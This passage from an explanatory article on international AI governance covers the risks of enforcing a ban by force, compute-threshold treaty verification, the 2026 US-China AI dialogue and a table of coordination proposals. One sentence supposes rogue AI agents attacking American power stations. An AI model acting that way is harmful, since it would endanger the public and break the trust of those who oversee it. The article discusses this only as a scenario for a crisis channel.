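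States have used force to stop weapons programs, sometimes by mistake. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction it no longer had, and the war killed well over 100,000 people. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. If Rendall and colleagues are right that nuclear-armed rivals are unlikely to attack each other over AI work, the strongest states could break a ban with little fear of attack.

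Supporters of a halt can reply that states may bomb each other's AI projects even without one. Under an agreed ban, everyone would at least know in advance what was forbidden, and inspections might prevent some false alarms. A government that believed superintelligence would kill its own people would have no reason to cheat. This reply works as long as governments agree about the danger. If they don't, one government may see a project as lifesaving research while another sees it as a threat to all life.

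Verification would also get harder over time. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and have inspectors monitor large groups of chips. But as methods improve, it takes less computing power to train an AI with a given ability. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, an AI that now takes 1,000 times the limit could be trained within it in a little over six years. The treaty would have to lower its limit repeatedly or restrict research as well.

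### What have the United States and China agreed?

The US and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to share control, divide the benefits or halt. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). During the visit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports.

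The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China's State Council called them an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The name is therefore not evidence that the governments are negotiating about machines far smarter than people.

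Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not explain what it meant. The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The leaders also agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has said how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

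A channel for communicating about AI incidents could prevent a war. If rogue AI agents attacked American power stations, Chinese officials could use it to quickly deny responsibility and offer evidence. But the channel would not reduce what either country would lose if the other developed advanced AI first.

### What each proposal needs

| Proposal | Trust | Verification | Rough equality of power | Technical progress |
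|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trade | High, unless contracts enforce themselves | Proof that each side has given up what it promised | Needed until such contracts exist | Unbreakable contracts and protection against threats |
| One AI for several parties | Low at signing, higher once someone loses a bet | Proof that the AI follows the agreed rule | Needed for as long as a party could seize the AI | Reliable alignment and honest measures of each side's beliefs |
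| Joint project or shared benefits | Moderate with joint control, high with a promise to pay later | Inspections that can find secret projects | Needed if the winner could refuse to pay | Ways to divide control of chips and models |
| Many AIs under common rules | Moderate | Early warning that one group is pulling ahead | Essential, unless the strongest group is committed to toleration | AIs that adapt to local norms and keep to shared limits |
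| A halt | Low if everyone fears the same disaster, high otherwise | Monitoring of chips, data centers and eventually research | Helpful, since weak states can't punish strong ones | Better monitoring at first, and reliable alignment before the halt can end |
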